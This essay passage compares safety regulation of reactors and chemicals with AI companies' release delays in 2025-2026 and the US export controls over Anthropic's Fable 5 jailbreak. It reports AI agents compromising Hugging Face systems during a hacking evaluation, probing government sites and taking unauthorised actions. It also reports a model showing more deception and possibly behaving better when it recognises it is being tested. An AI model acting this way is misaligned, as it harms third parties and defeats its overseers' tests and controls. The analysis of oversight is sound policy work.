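The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was more systematic. It used "fault trees", which broke an accident down into failures of individual parts and combined their probabilities. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a wiring fault also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. An engineer who looked at each pump separately would miss the wiring fault, which causes most of these joint failures.

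A draft of the study in August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that many experts expected. Most of the estimated risk came from small leaks, human error and shared faults. Critics attacked the study's data and its comparisons with other dangers, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, partly rejected it. That March, a small loss of coolant and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which restored much of the study's reputation.

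The NRC's plan after the accident included safety goals (NRC, *Task V.A*), which the commission approved in June 1986. Cancer deaths from running a reactor should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). If 2 in every 1,000 people die of cancer each year, the goal allows 2 more deaths per million people. But the NRC decided these were "goals", not limits, so a reactor would not automatically have to close for missing one.

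### Why the reactor orders stopped

The slowdown in American reactor orders began before Three Mile Island and the safety goals. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only 4 in 1975 and none after 1978. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but it stalled after the 1973 oil shock and then grew more slowly. Interest rates and construction costs rose. Utilities cancelled coal plants in the same period, which suggests that demand and finance mattered more than doubts about nuclear safety. Three Mile Island made things worse for reactors already under construction, because the NRC required changes to them.

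The lack of a standard could still have raised costs. When engineers discovered a new kind of accident, companies had no number for "safe enough" and so no clear way to show that they had done enough. In 1966, for example, experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment building. The AEC's draft list of general design criteria grew from about two dozen in 1965 to 70 in 1967. The NRC later hoped that safety goals would make regulation more predictable.

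An early standard could also have stopped reactors sooner. If the AEC had required a meltdown risk of no more than one in a million in 1965, and had been able to measure that risk, many of the reactors that utilities were ordering would probably have failed to meet the standard. The AEC's uncertainty about the risk let construction go ahead, and the later discovery that meltdowns were more likely than expected gave regulators good reason to ask for changes.

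France's experience is evidence that the lack of a numerical safety standard did little to cause the fall in American reactor orders. France built more than 50 reactors, mostly after 1974, but did not complete its first full probabilistic safety assessments until 1990. A state-owned utility repeated a few standard designs, and the government supported the programme for decades. In the United States, orders did not recover after the 1986 safety goals were set. The delay in setting a standard probably added to the cost of American reactors, but slower growth in electricity demand and expensive borrowing explain the sudden fall in orders much better.

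### How well Collingridge's dilemma fits

People knew more about the risks at the start than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Doctors had evidence that asbestos was dangerous long before the 1976 law, surgeons had already abandoned earlier metal-on-metal hips, and the AEC had estimated the damage from a severe reactor accident in 1957. But they lacked measures, such as the probability of a reactor accident or a safety threshold for a chemical, that would let them turn this knowledge into a decision.

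Wider use of a technology did not always show whether it was safe. Many chemicals had been on sale for decades without anyone collecting basic safety data on them. Problems with the ASR hip implant were discovered within a few years because Australia and Britain were tracking patients.

The dilemma's claim about control is more convincing, at least for products already in use, which were much harder to remove than to stop selling. Surgeons could stop implanting the ASR at once, but removing one meant another operation. Utilities stopped ordering reactors while dozens of existing ones kept running, and asbestos remains in old buildings. Similarly, an AI company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

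The hip implants spread quickly and then stopped abruptly, and the reactors loosely followed the same pattern. Buyers of both had alternatives, since surgeons could return to plastic-lined hips and utilities could burn coal or build nothing. Asbestos declined over many years as lawsuits accumulated. Most other chemicals on the 1979 list were never stopped, partly because nobody had produced the data that might have prompted it. A missing metric made the early spread easier in all three cases, but the later stops required something else as well, such as visible failures, lawsuits or a fall in demand.

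### The technologies nobody remembers

We can't estimate from these histories how often untested technologies turn out badly, because people remember asbestos and the ASR for the harm they did. Historians rarely write about products that spread without a test and caused no trouble, so a list of famous cases makes both disasters and abrupt stops look more common than they are.

The EPA's reviews of new chemicals are a less biased sample, since they covered every chemical that companies submitted. By 2005 the reviews had led to action on about 11% of these chemicals, counting those that companies withdrew. But the agency mostly relied on predictions, so the share that would have caused harm could be higher or lower.

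Mobile phones spread before regulators limited users' exposure to their radio energy, and the harm people feared has largely not appeared. Handheld phones went on sale in the United States in 1983. The country's communications regulator did not limit how much radio energy a phone could deposit in a user's head until 1996, when more than 30 million Americans had mobile phone subscriptions. Manufacturers met the limit and sales kept growing. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the World Health Organization and found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer. Phones do contribute to road deaths by distracting drivers, but the limit on radio energy was never meant to address that danger.

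The historical record also understates harms that are hard to detect. Registries record hip implants that fail within five years, but a chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common cancer may never be noticed. Some technologies may seem harmless only because nobody has studied them.

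## What AI companies did when their tests fell short

No American law requires a frontier AI model to pass a safety test before release, so a missing test gives developers no legal reason to wait. Even so, between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least eleven delays, pauses or restrictions that they attributed to safety. A missing or inconclusive test was the main reason for only about three. Most of the others followed incidents, failed tests, or tests that worked and revealed something dangerous.

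### Release decisions and their causes

Companies began holding models back when the models were still weak. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Nobody knew how to measure that risk in advance. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones. The missing test therefore delayed the full model by nine months.

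OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent much of the time between on safety work, including asking outside experts to look for dangers. But Microsoft's Bing Chat had been running on GPT-4 since February, so some members of the public used the model for five weeks before its official release.

The table sorts later decisions by the main reason the company or press reports gave. A "failed test" means that a model or its safeguards fell short of the company's own standard. A "missing test" means that the company could not tell whether the model was safe enough, in some cases because its test results were unclear. "Danger found" means that the tests worked and showed a dangerous ability. The months are those of the announcement or report, which sometimes came well after the decision.

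| Month | Model or work affected | What the company did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 | Released it about seven weeks after the target date | Unrelated to safety |
| May 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Postponed release | Unrelated to safety |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Added safeguards, with no announced delay | Missing test |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Delayed release by about three weeks | Missing test |
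| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Gave access to selected users only | Danger found |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Released it with extra safeguards | Danger found |
| July 2026 | An OpenAI model for long tasks | Paused internal access | Incident |
| August 2026 | OpenAI models in training | Paused some training for two weeks | Incident |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Slowed development and release for several weeks | Missing test, then danger found |
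| August 2026 | Unreleased Anthropic models | Paused some training for several weeks | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | Paused training for 11 days | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved it | Failed test |
| November 2026 | New Anthropic models | Paused general release for an undisclosed time | Failed test |
| November 2026 | An Anthropic frontier model | Limited employees' use of it | Missing test |
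| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Delayed the start of training by at least six weeks | Higher standard, with no failed test or incident |

### When a company cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had crossed the company's capability threshold for models that could "substantially increase" someone's ability to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had ruled out this level of danger for its previous models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

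Ruling out an ability is harder than finding one. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars. A model with that success rate has a 5% chance of failing 10 times in a row. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit falls to 3%. Even then, someone with better tools or more patience than the testers might get the model to succeed.

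Under its policy, Anthropic counted missing evidence against Opus 4, as an approval regime would. But it could release the model without waiting for a better test, as long as it protected the model against misuse, which it could do without knowing exactly how dangerous the model was. The safeguards included extra AI systems that scan for dangerous requests, ways to detect "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around a model's safeguards), and a plan for fixing new jailbreaks.

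Anthropic required those safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model for weapons and set seven criteria for showing that they did. Its evidence came from automated tests, people paid to attack the system, and a bounty for anyone who found a way through. Anthropic did not design the safeguards to stop every jailbreak or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

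Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it announced the decision. Work on the safeguards may have held up the launch, but Anthropic did not report a delay. An agreed test might have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary and spared the company the expense, or it might have confirmed the danger and led to the same safeguards. It isn't clear that customers would have got the model much sooner in either case.

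OpenAI took a similar approach to the risk of hacking. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg, 2025). It released the first model it treated this way in February 2026. A company that treats a model as high-risk can release it without waiting for a conclusive test, provided it has safeguards ready.

Safeguards of this kind offer little protection once a model's weights are public. In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back afterwards. OpenAI researchers then trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies stayed below OpenAI's High level, and the company published the model on 5 August.

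The missing test delayed the release by about three weeks. This was a sound use of option value because OpenAI could not reverse the release, expected the evidence soon, and stopped waiting once it had the evidence. OpenAI had already postponed the same model in June for other reasons, so the safety tests account for only the second part of the total delay.

### The two hacking models of April 2026

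Two releases in April 2026 allow a comparison between a company that had a threshold for hacking and one that did not. Anthropic had dropped hacking from its thresholds in February. Anterola and colleagues note that it kept testing for the ability but that no result committed it to adding safeguards. OpenAI still applied its High level, which covered models that could automate the discovery and use of important security flaws as well as whole attacks.

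OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted the same simulated attack, which takes 32 steps and always begins from the same entry point. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the gap is uncertain: a difference at least this large would appear about 17% of the time even if the two models had the same overall success rate. Both models sometimes finished the attack, but only OpenAI had a written rule that required a response.

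Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a missing threshold speeds release. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, applied the safeguards for that level and released the model to paying customers the same month. According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos was too powerful for public release, after the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in internal testing. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

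The February version of Anthropic's policy promised only to match competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Two months later, Anthropic kept its best model from most paying customers, although no threshold in its policy required it to.

Having a threshold may even have helped OpenAI release GPT-5.5 quickly. By April the company had been treating models as High in hacking for two months, so it had working safeguards and a rule for when to use them. Anthropic had to decide from scratch what would make Mythos safe enough to sell. Henry and Ottaviani's model would predict a difference in this direction, because firms in the model do better when the evaluator commits to a standard in advance.

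Other explanations are at least as good. Mythos Preview was probably better at hacking than the other model. A company can also find it convenient to sell an expensive model to only a few customers, whatever it thinks about safety. The comparison is evidence against the idea that a missing threshold always speeds release, but two models are too few to show that the missing threshold caused a delay in this case.

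Later in 2026 Anthropic sold a model of this kind to the public by adding safeguards. It called this version Fable 5, and judged the version without safeguards, Mythos 5, too risky to release publicly. The US government soon restricted Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Fable could also threaten national security if people could easily jailbreak it. The public release therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked, which a more accurate measurement of the model's hacking ability would not have shown.

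### OpenAI's summer of incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. The model's persistence also gave it more opportunities to take actions that nobody wanted. During limited internal use, employees saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

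This is a small-scale example of Joshua Gans's argument that people learn about harms through use, though here employees learned about them before customers had the model. The case is still hard for an outside reader to classify, because OpenAI had tests and the model had got far enough through them for staff to start using it. The metric was weak, but nobody recognised how until the incident.

In a more serious incident, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first stopped some of its research computers from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

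The disruption went beyond those two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Many smaller jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. If the monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

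OpenAI mainly needed stronger containment, which took engineers time to build, so an agreed safety metric would not have prevented most of this delay. The company also began to require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, and a better test of this might have let work resume sooner. It restarted the large training run on 28 August without publishing the standard of evidence the run had met.

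### The first Critical rating

While OpenAI was securing its research systems, it got worrying test results from a forthcoming model called Astra. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

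By 1 September the doubt was resolved, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known security flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI assembled a second set of 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

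OpenAI had much less evidence for judging whether the safeguards were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

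These are large improvements, but *Path to Astra* gives no refusal rate below which OpenAI would have withheld the model. The company had published a definition of "too dangerous to release without strong safeguards" but had no comparable definition of "strong". It concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Astra's perfect record in the second test could also be misleading, because the model may have behaved unusually well if it recognised that it was being tested.

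OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in early September and limited its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. The model was on sale by 11 September, no more than five weeks after the first warning. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a definite rating, but it was building safeguards during that time. A test that had settled the question on 7 August would probably have saved little time, because Astra would still have needed the safeguards.

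OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, less than three weeks after *Path to Astra* appeared. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second such pause in three months. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so any effect on customers would have come through later models.

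### A model below the bar

On 28 September, with that pause still in force, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, also reported more deception.

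Here a safety test seems to have worked as people usually want. OpenAI measured GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, found it worse than the company's standard allowed, and did not sell the model. Without the test, OpenAI might well have released it in October. Customers instead waited roughly a month longer for an improved successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November.

However, OpenAI set the threshold itself and did not publish it, so this was not an agreed metric. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same threshold a few weeks earlier. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about AI safety, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking careful. The explanation may still be true, since a company that wanted only good publicity could have found an easier way to get it than withdrawing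 a product.

### Safety cases inside one company

On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes a more formal way of making such decisions. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because a more capable model can behave in unfamiliar ways, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear industries.

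The proposal applies safety cases unusually early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, but OpenAI would ask for one while a model is still being trained. The early timing makes sense after a summer in which the company's models caused trouble during training and evaluation, but the safety case then has to cover a system that will keep changing until training ends.

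By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI acknowledges there that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

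In effect, the company has set up its own process for approving models. When there is no agreed safety metric, it can approve a model based on a safety case, which is an argument that the model is safe enough to release. But the people who decide whether to accept that argument work for the company that wants to sell the model, and there is no agreed standard for how convincing it must be.

### Anthropic's pauses

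When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The dates suggest that Anthropic made its argument during its own pause.

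Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return only after their teams had met certain security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Anthropic also stopped outsiders' hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and had not said when they would resume. An incident during testing therefore left the company, for a while, with less evidence about the models it was preparing to release.

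Amodei disclosed more on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It describes three separate delays:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect dangerous requests.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls.
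- It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Some news reports confused a delay in training with a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the release of a finished model, in both its headline and its description. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a pause in release, though the details in the article concern training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguishes the two. Johnson quotes Amodei's passage on paused releases, which does not say how long the pauses lasted or which models they affected.

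The delays had different causes. The release pause followed something close to a failed test. Anthropic found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, so it knew which safeguards to improve. In the second case, staff had not finished testing, so they could not yet say whether wider internal use was safe.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it decided that its next generation of models would need better alignment and better protection against theft of the weights, and it wanted time to work on both. The delay did not follow a bad result or an incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. It has published no pass mark, so it alone judges when its progress is sufficient. An agreed metric could shorten the delay if it showed that the work was done, or lengthen it if it showed that Anthropic was too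 easily satisfied.

How far the delay will set Anthropic back is also unclear. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. One replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety, which is hard to fake. According to Nolan, dozens of technical staff had already moved from model-building teams, and more than 100 others were moving.

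The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. One morning's price is weak evidence of how much the delay cost the company, particularly for such a new stock, but it is a reason to doubt that competition always makes caution too damaging for companies.

### Ordinary delays

AI companies also miss release dates for reasons unrelated to safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Elon Musk had promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but its pretraining didn't finish until early January 2025, and the model came out in February.

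Google's delay in releasing Gemini Ultra is harder to classify. The company announced the model in December 2023 and released it two months later, saying that it was completing safety checks and refining the model. The Information had reported that Google put off launch events because Gemini handled some non-English questions unreliably. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell from the two-month gap how much each contributed.

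These cases suggest that safety delays last roughly three to six weeks. That is about as long as an ordinary schedule slip and much shorter than the years by which unresolved measures delayed some antibiotics. It is also too short to identify from release dates alone. If OpenAI had blamed technical problems for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company would have found the date suspicious.

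A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company might withdraw it for commercial reasons alone. Shortages can also restrict access. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computers. This restriction was unrelated to the Critical rating.

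### Decisions that nobody announced

The record contains only what companies chose to disclose or reporters discovered. All thirteen safety decisions in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish a lot about safety and compete to be seen as taking it seriously. Johnson writes that models from Google and Meta also escaped their testing environments during the summer of 2026. The record includes no safety pause by either company. They may have paused quietly, fixed the problem without pausing, or carried on.

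The share of the table's entries that involve a missing test is a poor estimate of how often missing tests cause delay, because what companies choose to disclose could bias the table either way. A company gains more from announcing a cautious decision than from announcing that it released a model after an inconclusive test, so the table probably leaves out many cases in which a missing test did not change the release date. It may also leave out models that companies abandoned early for safety reasons, because those models never had an announced release date.

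Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson. If those evaluators can publish what they find, they could confirm whether a pause stopped the work that the company said it had stopped.

A company that withholds a model from customers may still use it internally. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that did not by itself prevent employees from using the model. With its long-task model, OpenAI did pause internal access in July. Its governance framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

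To address part of this problem, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz describes the wait as experimental. After the wait, Anthropic could use a model to help build its successor before releasing the first model to customers.

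## How governments, insurers and buyers act without agreed tests

A government can order a model off the market, an insurer can refuse to cover it and a customer can decline to buy it, even when its developer considers it ready. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing the standard they had failed. A month later, the European Union postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI while the technical standards for meeting them were unfinished. Some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. Customers say in surveys that they worry about mistakes and regulation, but most of those who have a use for AI keep buying it.

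### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It made Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, generally available, and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release.

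Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too.

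The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It used export-control law to require a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had turned off both models for everyone.

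The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

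### Two standards for safeguards

Anthropic's standard is the easier one to reconstruct. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that some jailbreaks will always exist. It aimed to make each one either narrow or very hard to find, and to monitor use closely enough to catch people who succeeded. It argued that with these defences, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on sale.

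By that standard the Amazon finding was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it named the models, so Amazon and the government, which both had the original report, could repeat the work.

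The government never published its standard. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That explains why officials were worried, but not how good a developer's safeguards have to be. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

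Anthropic was probably right about that. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. The institute had also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, which Anthropic disclosed when it released the model. If officials approved the release, as Anthropic maintains, they either approved a model that already failed a no-bypass standard or adopted that standard within the next three days.

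Officials may instead have accepted that some jailbreaks are tolerable but considered this one much more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking ability of the more advanced model, while Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Nobody has published a neutral assessment that settles this.

Members of Congress could not tell what the standard was either. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to ask Lutnick what evidence the department had required, whether it had judged every company's models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation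 of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision because the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global's account of the hearing gives no threshold.

Later testing makes it harder to believe that the government applied one rule to everyone. In July the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to bypass the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each bypassed for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and a bypass matters more in a model that is better at hacking. Still, Grok and Gemini would have failed any rule requiring unbreakable safeguards.

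### A patch and three promises

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work on "protocols and standards" but did not explain what they would contain. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available for three days before it was withdrawn, went back on sale on 1 July after nearly three weeks.

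In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change", in the words of a letter quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

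Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the testers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, even the department that had acted against the original safeguards did not think they had clearly failed.

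According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. But the department published no threshold that Fable 5 had to meet, and another developer could not tell from the outcome whether its own model might face a similar order.

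A missing standard is only part of the explanation, because the government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. They had clashed over military uses of Claude earlier in the year. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

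An agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is might have shortened the argument, since the two sides could have tested the Amazon finding together and compared the result with a known limit. It would not necessarily have got Fable 5 to customers sooner. If the limit had been no jailbreaks at all, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5.

The dispute also affected OpenAI, a competitor. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports, and delayed the full public launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". None of the reports mention a test that GPT-5.6 had failed.

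Showing a model to the government before release is still formally voluntary. But the think tank CEPA argues that the action against Anthropic turned voluntary review into required oversight, and Kessler's testimony supports this. Kessler said companies now know that the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary route. CAISI has separately agreed to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For the most capable models, the United States has therefore moved partway from an open regime to an approval regime without first settling what a developer must show.

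### Drafts of a shared standard

After the dispute, Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that had access to Mythos. The draft that Anthropic published in July rates a jailbreak from 0 (no more than informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the last. The rating combines four scores:

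- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the first score is zero, the overall rating is zero whatever the other scores are. Otherwise the scores set a minimum rating, and the people assessing the jailbreak can rate it above that minimum but not below.

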